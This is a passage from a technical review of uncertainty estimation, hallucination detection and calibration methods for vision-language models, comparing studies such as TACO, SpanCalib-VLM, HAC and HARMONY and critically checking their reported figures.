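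Seifi and colleagues computed entropy after a cutoff that keeps only the most probable candidates, up to a total probability of 90%. At temperature 0.1, this leaves only "50", so the entropy is exactly zero. With two candidates, the entropy is also zero for any split more uneven than about 55 to 45 at temperature 1. These sampling settings therefore erase most differences in uncertainty.

To measure entropy at temperature 1, the researchers had each model write a second answer and used it only for scoring. They argue that the logits saved from the first answer aren't enough, because sampling a different token changes every distribution after it.

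But the first token's distribution doesn't depend on any earlier choice, so for a one-token answer, such as an option number, the raw logits from the original run give the same entropy without a second generation. For longer answers, we can compute temperature-1 entropy at each token of the answer the user receives. The study used a different score and didn't test this one, but it takes almost no extra compute and is worth trying first.

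The results behind the short-answer average also differ by format. On MMMU, token entropy at temperature 1 scored 0.72 and kernel language entropy scored 0.68, while on ScienceQA they were almost equal. On MM-Vet, the only short-answer dataset with free-form answers, kernel language entropy scored higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.74.

Repeated sampling reveals little about uncertainty in multiple choice, because the model tends to pick the same option each time. Ten samples fell into an average of 1.4 groups on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, compared with 5.6 on MM-Vet. When Seifi and colleagues removed the options from ScienceQA and MMMU, accuracy dropped from 65% to 36%, but token entropy still performed nearly as well as the sampling-based kernel language entropy (0.79 against 0.81). Token entropy therefore seems a reasonable choice for short open-ended answers, though repeated sampling may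 be somewhat better.

The MM-Vet results for semantic entropy look unreliable. It scored 0.71, which Seifi and colleagues attribute to the limits of grouping samples by meaning. In two of their published examples, token entropy at temperature 1 is zero, so all ten samples should be identical. Kernel language entropy is 0.15, its value when all ten agree, but semantic entropy is 2.30, or log 10, as if every sample had a different meaning. The grouping step seems to have failed on these questions. If it failed often, the study underestimates how well semantic entropy works on short free-form answers.

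### Why the best method changes with length

The two versions of MM-Vet give the clearest evidence on length, because only the instruction differs.

| Method | Brief answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Abstention prompt | 0.66 | 0.53 |

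In a detailed answer, the least certain token is more likely to be filler. The second generation may also diverge from the first, and then its entropy applies to words the user never sees.

P(true) improved, and Seifi and colleagues suggest that a complete answer gives the model more to judge. The abstention prompt stopped working because the instruction to give a detailed answer discouraged abstaining, and the share of "unknown" responses fell from 16.8% to 3.3%.

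Part of the change may come from a length limit. The study stopped every answer at 170 tokens, and the Qwen3-VL models reached this limit on almost all the long questions. Their accuracy on MM-Vet fell by 8 to 9 percentage points when they had to answer in detail, while the average for the other nine models rose slightly. Some Qwen3-VL answers marked wrong may therefore have been cut off before the relevant fact. The study also provides little evidence about answers of several hundred words.

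On sentence-length answers, P(true) had the highest AUROC. Seifi and colleagues suggest that self-assessment suits these questions because each concerns a single fact, so one verdict can cover the whole answer. Abstention was fairly common, at 13.3%. Some of the published examples ask whether a cat is mad or a cyclist is tired, and the reference answer is yes or no. "Unknown" is a sensible response here. It raises the AUROC because the model's original answer disagreed with the reference, but the question, rather than the model, may be at fault.

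### Larger models judge themselves better

Among the methods compared across model sizes, only P(true) had an AUROC that rose steadily with size. It averaged 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters, 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion. Kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75, and maximum token entropy at temperature 1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.68.

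On long answers from the largest models, P(true) scored 0.76 and kernel language entropy scored 0.72. Self-assessment can therefore replace ten extra samples for large models, but usually not for small ones.

P(true) still needs a threshold suited to the type of question. Its AUROC on ScienceQA was 0.77, but when Seifi and colleagues used one threshold for all benchmarks, it correctly classified only 64.3% of the ScienceQA answers as right or wrong. Classifying every answer as right would have been correct for 84.9% of them.

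### Choosing a method by answer length

Seifi and colleagues turn these results into a simple router that chooses a score based on the number of words in the model's answer. It uses maximum token entropy at temperature 1 for answers of up to 5 words and P(true) for longer ones. It sets separate thresholds for answers of up to 5, 6 to 60, and more than 60 words, and converts the scores to error probabilities so that it can compare answers of different lengths.

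This router takes two passes and has an average AUROC of 0.74, the same as kernel language entropy, which takes eleven passes. Using kernel language entropy for the long answers takes more compute but doesn't improve the router's AUROC.

An optional third pass repeats the question with the abstention prompt. If the model writes "unknown", the system treats its original answer as more uncertain than any answer not flagged this way. This override raises the average AUROC to 0.79. The improvement is largest on sentence-length answers, from 0.72 to 0.79, and smallest on long ones, from 0.73 to 0.74.

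But the override barely changes how many questions the system can answer at 20% risk. Average coverage is 0.48 with or without it. Most of the errors it catches probably already ranked too low to be answered at that risk limit, so moving them further down improves AUROC but not coverage. The override helps more with a fixed threshold, where the share of answers classified correctly rises from 72.1% to 74.6%.

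The researchers also chose the router's rules after seeing which methods did best on these benchmarks. A test on new datasets would show how much of the router's advantage carries over.

### Coverage and calibration remain poor

None of the methods came close to the coverage that perfect ranking would allow.

| Answer length | Best single method | Coverage at 20% risk | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
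| Short | Kernel language entropy | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Sentence | P(true) | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Long | P(true) | 0.36 | 0.70 |

For long answers, the best method achieved about half of the possible coverage. The main obstacle is wrong answers with low uncertainty scores, which use up the error allowance early.

The choice of model matters more for coverage than for AUROC. Averaged over three of the methods, coverage ranged from 0.20 to 0.61 across the twelve models, largely because their accuracy varied, while AUROC ranged only from 0.67 to 0.75. A better model may therefore do more than a better uncertainty estimator to increase the number of questions a system can answer at a fixed error rate.

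Recalibration didn't solve the problem either. Seifi and colleagues converted each score to an error probability using questions with known answers. The resulting ECEs ranged from 0.109 to 0.131, compared with 0.110 for a constant forecast of the overall error rate. They used one conversion for all benchmarks, although average accuracy ranged from 46% on MMMU to 85% on ScienceQA, so even a useful score could give error probabilities that were too high on one dataset and too low on another.

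The Brier score shows that the estimates still contained information. It was lower for kernel language entropy (0.192) than for the constant forecast (0.233).

### How far to trust the comparison

The long-answer results use 278 questions, 218 from MM-Vet and 60 from LLaVA-Bench. The two datasets have equal weight in the long-answer averages despite their different sizes, and the MM-Vet questions also appear in the short-answer set. Only one dataset covers sentence-length answers. Two of the three short-answer benchmarks are multiple choice, so the model picks an option number instead of giving an open-ended answer.

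All the correctness labels come from GPT-4o. The four sampling methods share one entailment model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the same misjudgment can affect all four. Kernel language entropy used the samples collected for semantic entropy, which makes the comparison between them more direct but means kernel language entropy wasn't tested independently.

The study also leaves out VIG-TUQ and VAUQ. Either could work better than plain token entropy on short answers, particularly when the language prior is misleading, but we can't rank them against P(true) or kernel language entropy from the published results.

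### When token and stated confidence disagree

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares token probabilities with stated confidence on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Its main test covers five open models plus GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Token confidence is the probability of the chosen option's label. Stated confidence is the percentage the model gives each option when asked.

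Neither signal worked everywhere. The table gives four examples, including results for a method that combines the two signals. The single-signal ECE is the lower of the two signals' ECEs.

| Model and benchmark | Token AUROC | Stated AUROC | Combined AUROC | Single ECE | Combined ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ConBench | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, MMBench | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
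| InternVL2.5-4B, MMMU-Pro | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMMU-Pro | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The two AUROCs below 0.5 mean that the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Token confidence ranked answers better than stated confidence for all the open models on MMBench, ConBench and ScienceQA, but stated confidence often did better on MMMU-Pro, a harder test covering many academic subjects.

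One of the paper's most striking failures, GPT-4o's token confidence on the diagram questions in AI2D, may be an error. The AUROC was 0.53 and the ECE was 0.55. The paper's precision-recall scores, reported with and without an adjustment for accuracy, imply that GPT-4o answered about 21% of the questions correctly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and the much smaller MiniCPM-V-2.6 got about 79%. A mismatch between option labels and answers seems a more likely cause than a lack of ability, so this result is weak evidence against token confidence.

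The method for combining the signals is a logistic regression with five inputs:

- token confidence;
- stated confidence;
- how closely they agree;
- the gap between the two most probable options;
- the entropy over all options, with its sign reversed.

Agreement between token confidence p and stated confidence s is exp(−(p − s)²/τ), where τ sets how quickly agreement falls as the two move apart. With a token confidence of 0.64, a stated confidence of 0.95 and an illustrative τ of 0.1, agreement is 0.38. The regression's weights can't be negative, so raising one input while the others stay the same never lowers the combined confidence. A final adjustment shifts the results until the average confidence matches the model's accuracy on held-out questions.

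This reduced ECE in most cases, but its effect on ranking was mixed. In the last row of the table, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.02 while AUROC dropped from 0.70 to 0.60. The final adjustment can lower ECE by itself, but it doesn't change the ranking. The combination improved ranking in other cases, such as MiniCPM-V-2.6 on ConBench, where AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.75.

Stated confidence may be more useful with closed models than results from open models suggest. On MMBench, Dang and colleagues report ECEs of about 0.04 to 0.05 for the stated confidence of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 0.38 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All these models have since been superseded, and the study didn't test open-ended answers. Anyone using a newer closed model should first check whether the service returns token probabilities and, if it does, compare them with stated confidence on questions like those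 the model will answer.

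## Locating the uncertain parts of a long answer

Token entropy does little better than guessing on long answers, partly because a long answer often has no single correct label. Suppose a model describes a photo like this:

"A wooden table stands under a window. It holds a lamp, a glass of water and a box of 50 mg tablets. A spoon lies beside the glass. A clock hangs on the blue wall."

The description makes ten claims, about the table, its material, its position, the lamp, the glass, the box, the strength of the tablets, the spoon, the clock and the colour of the wall. Nine are true, but the photo contains no spoon. Labelling the whole answer right or wrong would mean either accepting the false claim or rejecting the nine true ones.

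A score for the whole answer also can't locate the error. *SpanUQ* (2026), which studies text-only models, points out that if every part of an answer gets the overall score, even a perfect whole-answer detector can't tell the true parts from the false ones. Maximum token entropy does point to one token, but in this example that token might be "stands", because "sits" would fit just as well.

### Splitting the answer into claims

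A system can score the parts of an answer separately:

1. Split the answer into claims, usually with a language model.
2. Match each claim to the tokens that state it, such as "50" and "mg" for the strength.
3. Score each claim from those tokens, for example by their highest entropy.
4. Check the claims against the image.
5. Flag the claims that fail, or rewrite the answer without them.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) notes that most uncertainty methods don't apply directly to one claim inside a long text. One of its solutions is to write five questions about each claim and average the uncertainty of the answers. We can ask a vision-language model yes-or-no questions about what a photo shows.

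The table gives invented results for four of the ten claims. The model answers five differently worded questions about each claim. The last two columns give two versions of its confidence in the majority answer, which are explained below.

| Claim | Highest token entropy | Answers | Self-consistency | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a lamp on the table | 0.90 | 5 yes | 1.00 | 0.96 |
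| The tablets are 50 mg | 0.95 | 5 yes | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| A spoon lies beside the glass | 1.10 | 4 no, 1 yes | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A clock hangs on the wall | 1.40 | 5 yes | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Token entropy makes the clock look more uncertain than the spoon because the model could have mentioned a picture or a shelf instead. The questions cover only whether the clock is there, and the model's uncertainty about that is low. Claim-conditioned probability would remove some of the uncertainty about which object to mention by ignoring candidates that begin a different claim.

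The system can now delete the sentence about the spoon. The strength, "50 mg", passes the check with less confidence than the lamp, and a mistake about it could hurt someone, so it is safer to keep it and flag it for the user than to rewrite it. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) describes a method between flagging and rewriting, which marks each wrong span, sorts it into one of six error types and suggests a correction.

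### Asking the model to check its own claims

*Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check with a method called TACO. A separate language model extracts claims about objects, attributes and relations from the description and turns each into a yes-or-no question. It rewords each question several times, because repeatedly sampled answers to the same question vary too little. The vision-language model answers every version using the image. The language model then rewrites the description to fit those answers, without access to the image.

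The questions are all phrased positively, such as "Is there a ball?" Both main models in the study often misunderstood negative versions such as "Isn't there a ball in the image?"

Self-consistency is the share of answers that match the majority. Self-confidence also uses the probability p(i) that the model gave to each answer:

self-confidence = (1/n) Σ p(i), summing only over answers that match the majority.

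For the spoon, suppose the four "no" answers have probabilities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.60. Self-consistency is 4/5, or 0.80, and self-confidence is 3.00/5, or 0.60.

As written, both formulas score the same majority answer, so their accuracies on yes-or-no questions couldn't differ, but the published accuracies do. The paper also describes averaging each answer's probability over all the wordings, which can overturn a narrow majority. If three wordings give "no" a probability of 0.55 and two give "yes" a probability of 0.95, "no" wins the vote, but "yes" has the higher average probability, at 0.65.

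AMBER, with 1,004 image descriptions, is the test closest to the example. The hallucination rate is the share of descriptions that contain any hallucination, and coverage measures how many of the objects in an image its description mentions.

| Model | Hallucination rate, before | After TACO | Coverage, before | After TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.5% | 28.8% | 51.1% | 49.0% |
| CogVLM2 | 50.9% | 37.1% | 61.9% | 59.0% |
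| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.8% | 28.4% | 63.3% | 61.9% |

The first two rows use self-confidence and the third uses self-consistency. For the two models tested with both methods, hallucination rates differed between methods by at most half a percentage point, so token probabilities added almost nothing to a count of answers. They helped more on POPE, a set of 9,000 yes-or-no questions about objects, where self-confidence was always more accurate than self-consistency, by up to 1.4 points.

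TACO also raised CogVLM2's accuracy on HallusionBench, a set of adversarial yes-or-no questions, from 53.1% to 63.9%. Liu, Xuan and colleagues report gains on MME, a broader test of perception. But their claim that TACO consistently beats the alternatives is too strong. TACO lowered CogVLM2's accuracy on one part of POPE from 88.5% to 87.4%. Visual contrastive decoding, which compares token probabilities for the original and a distorted image, beat TACO on all three parts with that model. On MM-Hal, which has 96 open-ended questions, TACO cut LLaVA's hallucination rate from 69% to 52%. It cut CogVLM2's only from 53% to 51%, and that model's average quality score dropped.

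It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from splitting answers into claims. POPE's questions are already single claims, so there is nothing to split, yet TACO raised LLaVA's accuracy on one part of the benchmark from 83.5% to 89.0% even without rewording the questions. A different prompt or repeated sampling might explain that gain.

Because the same vision-language model writes and checks the description, it may also answer "yes" to every question about the spoon.

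### Marking the wrong characters

Another approach, tested in the 2026 competition SHROOM-Visions, is to mark the wrong words directly. The competition covered English, French, Italian and Chinese, and *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 teams took part. Given an image, a prompt and an answer, their systems estimated the probability that each character of the answer was part of a hallucination. They also classified errors as invention, mischaracterization, misreading, miscounting or other. In an example from *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), the image shows three apples and the answer is "There are five apples and a banana", so the errors are "five" and "a banana".

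The teams didn't have access to the original model's token probabilities, so the competition doesn't directly test token entropy. Some teams ran the finished answers through their own models to get token scores.

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, describe the dataset, which has 18,400 answers from five vision-language models and 1,600 that people wrote with deliberate errors. Three annotators marked the hallucinations in each answer. A character's target probability is the share of annotators who marked it, so it is 0.33 if one of the three did. Under the guidelines, a factual claim that the image can't confirm is a hallucination, but an expression of doubt such as "it looks like" is not. Many of the questions come from a dataset designed to provoke hallucinations, so ordinary answers probably contain fewer hallucinations.

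Two of the competition's metrics compare a system's marks with the annotators'. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of characters marked by both the system and at least one annotator, divided by the number marked by either. Spearman correlation measures how closely the system's ranking of the characters matches the annotators'.

IoU and the correlation both depend heavily on where annotators draw the boundaries. Suppose a system marks only "spoon" in the example. One annotator also marks "spoon", another marks "A spoon", and the third marks the whole sentence except the full stop. The system marked 5 of the 29 characters that at least one annotator marked, so IoU is 0.17, and the correlation is 0.45. If the third annotator had marked only "spoon", IoU would be 0.71 and the correlation would be 0.85.

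Annotators can mark the same answer very differently. In one real case, a model answering a question about a black sheep wrongly said the sheep was grazing. One annotator marked four short parts of the answer, another marked two longer parts, and a third marked the whole answer. *Mycelium* (2026) reports that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit of annotation and the metric.

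If nobody marked an answer, a system scores 1 for marking nothing and 0 for marking anything. In English, 15.5% of the test answers had no marks, so a baseline that never marks anything scores 0.155 on both correlation and IoU. The best average scores across the four languages were 0.58 for correlation and 0.51 for IoU. The top ranks are uncertain, with the English winner's 95% interval running from 1st to 10th.

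### Combining a cautious tagger with an overconfident generator

*SpanCalib-VLM* (Abebe and Moslem, 2026) combines a generator and a tagger. The generator is Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned with LoRA to output a list of hallucinated spans. The tagger processes the question and answer in a single pass, uses image features, and assigns each token a probability.

The generator found more of the hallucinated text but was overconfident. A span is either on its list or not, so text that one annotator in three marked can look as certain to be hallucinated as text that all three marked. The tagger learned to match the share of annotators who marked each piece of text, by minimizing the squared error. Its scores were more graded, but it marked too little, probably because most text has no marks and much of the rest has a target of only 0.33, so low predictions usually give a small error.

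The fused score for each character is

0.55 × tagger probability + 0.45 × generator mark,

where the mark is 1 inside a listed span and 0 elsewhere. If the generator lists "spoon" and the tagger gives it 0.40, the score is 0.67. If the generator doesn't list "clock" and the tagger gives it 0.30, the score is 0.17. A threshold of 0.3 would then flag only the spoon.

These are the results on the English validation set.

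| System | Correlation | IoU | IoU, answers with errors | IoU, clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger | 0.369 | 0.326 | 0.155 | 0.903 |
| Generator | 0.285 | 0.375 | 0.182 | 0.885 |
| Fused | 0.413 | 0.391 | 0.196 | 0.913 |

The last column doesn't fit the formula. Every character the generator marks scores at least 0.45, so with a threshold of 0.3 the tagger can add marks but never remove them. The fused system should therefore do no better than the generator on clean answers. The code may differ from the formula, or the rows may come from different runs.

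In the official English test, the fused system scored 0.32 for correlation and 0.25 for IoU, and ranked 20th. Abebe and Moslem attribute the drop in IoU to thresholds that didn't suit the new data, but much of it probably came from the test set having a smaller share of clean answers. Their figures imply that about 27% of the validation answers were clean, compared with 15.5% of the test answers. If the system had done equally well in both sets on clean and other answers, this difference alone would have lowered IoU from 0.39 to 0.31.

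The image features contributed little to the tagger. Without them, the fused system's correlation was still 0.413 and its IoU fell by only 0.003. The tagger seems to have learned mostly which kinds of wording tend to be wrong, and Abebe and Moslem acknowledge that it sometimes flags elaborate but correct descriptions.

They also treat the correlation as a measure of calibration, but halving every probability would leave it unchanged, as it would AUROC. This is true whether the correlation is Pearson, as they call it, or Spearman, as the competition's overview specifies.

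### Dependent errors and omissions

One false claim can make the next look certain. If a model mentions a spoon that isn't in the image, it might then give "silver" a high probability in "The spoon is silver" because a spoon is already in the text. Asking "Is the spoon silver?" might not expose the error either, because the question assumes that the spoon exists. A system should first check whether the object is in the image and, if it isn't, drop every claim that depends on it.

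Token scores can't reveal omissions. If the box in the photo carries a warning about driving and the description leaves it out, there is no token to score. SHROOM-Visions doesn't measure this, because Mickus and colleagues asked annotators to judge correctness, not completeness. The AMBER coverage figures suggest that omissions are common, and deleting doubtful claims makes them slightly more common. Someone who needs particular facts, such as the strength, the expiry date and any warnings, could ask about each one separately.

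### The cost of checking

With TACO, checking ten claims with five wordings of each question takes 50 calls to the vision-language model. It also takes twelve calls to the language model: one to extract the claims, ten to reword the questions and one to rewrite the answer. The yes-or-no answers are short and many calls can run at the same time, but this is still a lot of computation for a four-sentence answer.

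The SpanCalib-VLM tagger takes 0.19 seconds per answer. The generator takes 0.85 seconds, or 23.1 if it reasons in writing first. The fused system has to run both. The tagger reads at most 512 tokens of question and answer, so it misses any error after that point.

Checking only the claims with high token entropy would save time but let confident errors through. *CLOSE* (2026) uses confidence in the word choice as one of four signals for detecting hallucinated objects. The other three measure whether evidence from the image reached the word, whether the model's internal representation is unusual, and whether the language prior overrode the image. With Qwen3-VL-8B, 36% of the hallucinations triggered only one of the four signals, so relying on any single signal would miss some of them. *CLOSE* uses these signals to train a simple scorer, which reads the model's hidden state at the first token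 of each object's name. The scorer could help a system decide which objects to check, but a number such as "50 mg" would still need a separate question.

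## Calibrating the score without changing the model

The scorer in *CLOSE* learns from labelled examples while the vision-language model stays fixed. Labelled examples can also improve the score of a whole answer. We can use a hundred or so to fit a calibration map, which converts a raw score into a probability that the answer is right. If we have several thousand, we can train a separate model to detect errors that the raw score misses.

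### From a score to a probability

Fitting a calibration map takes four steps:

1. Collect questions like the ones users will ask, run the model on them, and label its answers right or wrong.
2. Set some of the labelled answers aside.
3. Fit the map on the rest.
4. Measure calibration and discrimination on the answers set aside and, if possible, on questions from another source.

The simplest map is temperature scaling, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes as rescaling the logits by a single temperature fitted on a validation set. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to the raw score s:

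p = σ(a × s + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can fit any rising pattern, but with few labels it also fits the noise.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about medicine labels and gives only three levels of confidence. Fitting Platt scaling to these invented results gives a = 24.8 and b = −23.17.

| Raw confidence | Answers | Share right | After Platt scaling | Share right, second dataset |
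|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 80% | 0.80 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 60% | 0.60 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 20 | 30% | 0.30 | 80% |

With one bin per level, the map cuts ECE from 0.34 to almost zero but leaves AUROC at 0.70. AUROC doesn't change because it depends only on the order of the scores, and a strictly increasing map preserves that order, including ties. For example, the eight wrong answers that scored 0.99 before scaling still rank above the 24 right answers that scored 0.95.

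Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly, because its flat steps turn different scores into ties. Temperature scaling can change it more if we apply it to the next-token logits instead of the finished score. Suppose the top candidate token in one answer has a probability of 0.88 and its only rival has 0.12, while the top candidate in another answer has 0.90 and a hundred rivals have 0.001 each. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the first candidate's probability to 0.73 and the second's to 0.23, which reverses their order.

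### When the questions change

The last column of the table shows why a map needs testing on new data. Suppose the second dataset has sharper photos, so the model makes far fewer mistakes at the same confidence levels. If the three levels are equally common in both datasets, the raw scores have an ECE of 0.06 on the second dataset. The map raises it to 0.28 because it corrects for overconfidence that is present in the first dataset but mostly absent from the second.

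This happens with real models too. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that calibration maps for image classifiers worked well on ordinary images and mild corruption, but under severe shifts they could leave calibration worse than no correction. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that, for text-only models, a calibrator based on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when moved between two maths datasets.

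A cutoff set on one dataset can still work on others. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) tested a related method on vision-language models. The method keeps enough answer options to include the right one 90% of the time. On average, the options it kept included the right one in 93.5% of cases on the dataset used to set the cutoff and in 92.8% on other datasets. But a cutoff set on MMMU-Pro reached only 83% on MMMU, so the guarantee can fail for a particular pair of datasets even when the average is above 90%.

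*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes new kinds of input from inputs that contain less information about the answer. A dark photo is an example of the second. In the earlier experiment with two small models, severe underexposure barely changed the token probabilities, although accuracy collapsed. A map fitted on well-lit photos would therefore receive almost the same score for a dark photo and return almost the same probability.

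### Overconfidence in medical answers

In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) tested calibration maps on eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-NeXT families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters. They pooled questions from the medical image datasets VQA-RAD, SLAKE (English part only) and VQA-Med-2019.

One of the two main confidence scores measured how often the model's answer recurred among 20 sampled answers grouped by meaning. The other was verbalized confidence. Token probability was not a main score.

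With the sampled answers, every model was overconfident by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 61%. Larger models were usually more accurate but no better calibrated, and changing the prompt didn't reliably help. The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger for open-ended questions than for questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.

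Calibration maps removed most of the error. The researchers split the data into five parts and rotated which parts they used to fit the maps and which they used to test them. These were the ECEs for verbalized confidence, averaged over the three 7B and 8B models.

| Questions | Raw | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-ended | 0.243 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| Open-ended | 0.419 | 0.042 | 0.035 |

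The best prompt for verbalized confidence, which asked for several candidate answers, only reduced the open-ended ECE to 0.356.

The study's main metric, a version of ECE with the same number of answers in each bin, fell only to about 0.10 on open-ended questions. Some of the remaining error may be due to chance. If each bin had 16 answers and half of them were right, the average gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 0.10 even with perfectly calibrated confidence.

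Platt scaling left AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression changed it by about 0.01 at most. Improving AUROC requires a calibration map with a second input that can move a high-scoring wrong answer below a low-scoring correct one.

### Adding a signal from the image

Byun and colleagues' hallucination-aware calibration (HAC) uses VASE, described earlier, as the second input, with ten samples for each version of the image. A high VASE score suggests that the answer is poorly grounded in the image. The main version of HAC extends Platt scaling:

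p = σ(a × c + b × h + d),

where c is the confidence, h is the VASE score, and the labelled answers determine a, b and d.

Take invented values of a = 3, b = −1.5 and d = −1. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a VASE score of 1.5 gets a probability of 0.40. One with a confidence of 0.85 and a VASE score of 0.3 gets 0.75, so the two change places. (A second version multiplies the confidence by a factor that shrinks as the VASE score rises. It performed about equally well.)

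These are the AUROCs on open-ended questions.

| Model | Sampled, raw | Sampled, HAC | Verbalized, raw | Verbalized, HAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.710 | 0.771 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.764 | 0.789 | 0.614 | 0.742 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.706 | 0.725 | 0.603 | 0.703 |

Across eight models, HAC raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points overall and 7.3 points on open-ended questions. Verbalized confidence gained most, probably because it started out weaker and because sampled confidence already measures some of what VASE measures.

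The extra signal improved calibration much less. Averaged over the models in the table and both kinds of confidence, the equal-count error was 0.096 with Platt scaling and 0.087 with HAC on open-ended questions, and 0.113 and 0.114 on closed-ended ones. Platt scaling alone gives nearly all the improvement over the raw scores.

Some of the AUROC gain is also available without labels. Semantic entropy reached 0.723 on LLaVA-NeXT-7B's open-ended answers, almost the same as HAC. HAC's lead was much larger on Qwen3-VL-8B, where it scored 0.770 and the best of six other uncertainty scores reached 0.668. The main comparison doesn't include VASE alone, so we can't tell how much the combination improves on VASE.

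On closed-ended questions, VASE correlated only weakly with correctness (−0.20 with sampled answers, compared with −0.48 on open-ended questions), and HAC's results were mixed. Replacing VASE with the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" raised AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 for InternVL3-8B. The logit gap comes from a single token and needs no extra samples, whereas VASE needs 20.

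HAC has only three numbers to fit, so it needs few labels. Most of the benefit appeared with 10 to 25 labelled answers, and the results levelled off at 100 to 200. When Byun and colleagues fitted HAC on each dataset and tested it on the others, the choice of dataset mattered little. But all three datasets consist of short questions about medical images, so a hospital whose questions look different should still fit HAC on its own data.

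### HARMONY: training a model to read the answer

A calibration map sees one or two numbers per answer. HARMONY, the method of Mushtaq and colleagues, gives a small trained network three kinds of information about every token:

- **The text:** the words of the question and the model's answer.
- **The token probabilities:** the probability of each answer token, sorted into one of eight levels.
- **The hidden states:** those of each question and answer token at one chosen layer of the vision-language model.

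HARMONY uses hidden states to capture whether the answer fits the image. It leaves out the image tokens' hidden states because the question comes after the image and the question's hidden states already carry visual information. Adding the image tokens to an older, simpler estimator didn't improve it.

A linear layer resizes the hidden states to fit VisualBERT, a transformer designed to combine text with image features. VisualBERT processes the answer as a sequence, so it can learn, for instance, that a low probability on "200" matters more than one on "The". HARMONY has 113 million trainable parameters in total. It outputs one reliability score and runs the vision-language model only once.

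To create the training labels, GPT-3.5 compares each answer with the annotators' answers and marks it correct if it matches any of them. This rule is lenient enough that the misreading "60 mg" from the tablet example would count as correct, because one of the ten annotators made the same mistake.

The researchers trained a separate estimator for each model and dataset. They used about 17,000 labelled answers for A-OKVQA, whose questions require reasoning and outside knowledge, and 20,500 for VizWiz. The table gives AUROCs on the test questions. MSF, the older estimator, comes from Whitehead and colleagues' work on selective answering and uses averaged or maximum hidden states. LARS uses the text and the token probabilities.

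| Dataset and model | Length-averaged token score | MSF | LARS | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, LLaVA-7B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| A-OKVQA, LLaVA-13B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| A-OKVQA, InstructBLIP | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| A-OKVQA, Qwen-VL | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| VizWiz, LLaVA-7B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| VizWiz, LLaVA-13B | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
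| VizWiz, InstructBLIP | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| VizWiz, Qwen-VL | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

On VizWiz, most of the improvement comes from training any estimator on hidden states, and HARMONY adds at most 0.024 to the better of the other two. On A-OKVQA, it adds between 0.017 and 0.050. Semantic entropy, which needs several samples but no labels, reached 0.81 on A-OKVQA for LLaVA-13B.

In an experiment with LLaVA-13B on A-OKVQA, using the text alone as input gave an AUROC of 0.59. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.80, adding hidden states instead raised it to 0.81, and using all three gave 0.84. The token probabilities and hidden states therefore share much, but not all, of their information.

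HARMONY's published figure for LLaVA-7B comes from the best of six layers, and the researchers seem to have compared the layers on the test questions. This inflates the figure a little, but even the worst layer scored 0.81, compared with 0.80 for LARS.

The higher AUROC also let the system answer more questions. On A-OKVQA with a 10% error limit, coverage for LLaVA-7B was 61% with HARMONY and 51% with LARS. On VizWiz, coverage was only 16% despite the higher AUROC, probably because the model gets many more of those questions wrong.

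HARMONY needed about 2,000 labelled answers to match the length-averaged token score and 6,000 to overtake the other trained estimators. With fewer than 2,000, it would be better to keep the token score and fit a calibration map to it. The published tests of HARMONY measure only ranking, so its scores also need a calibration map before anyone reads them as probabilities.

### MTRE: combining evidence from several tokens

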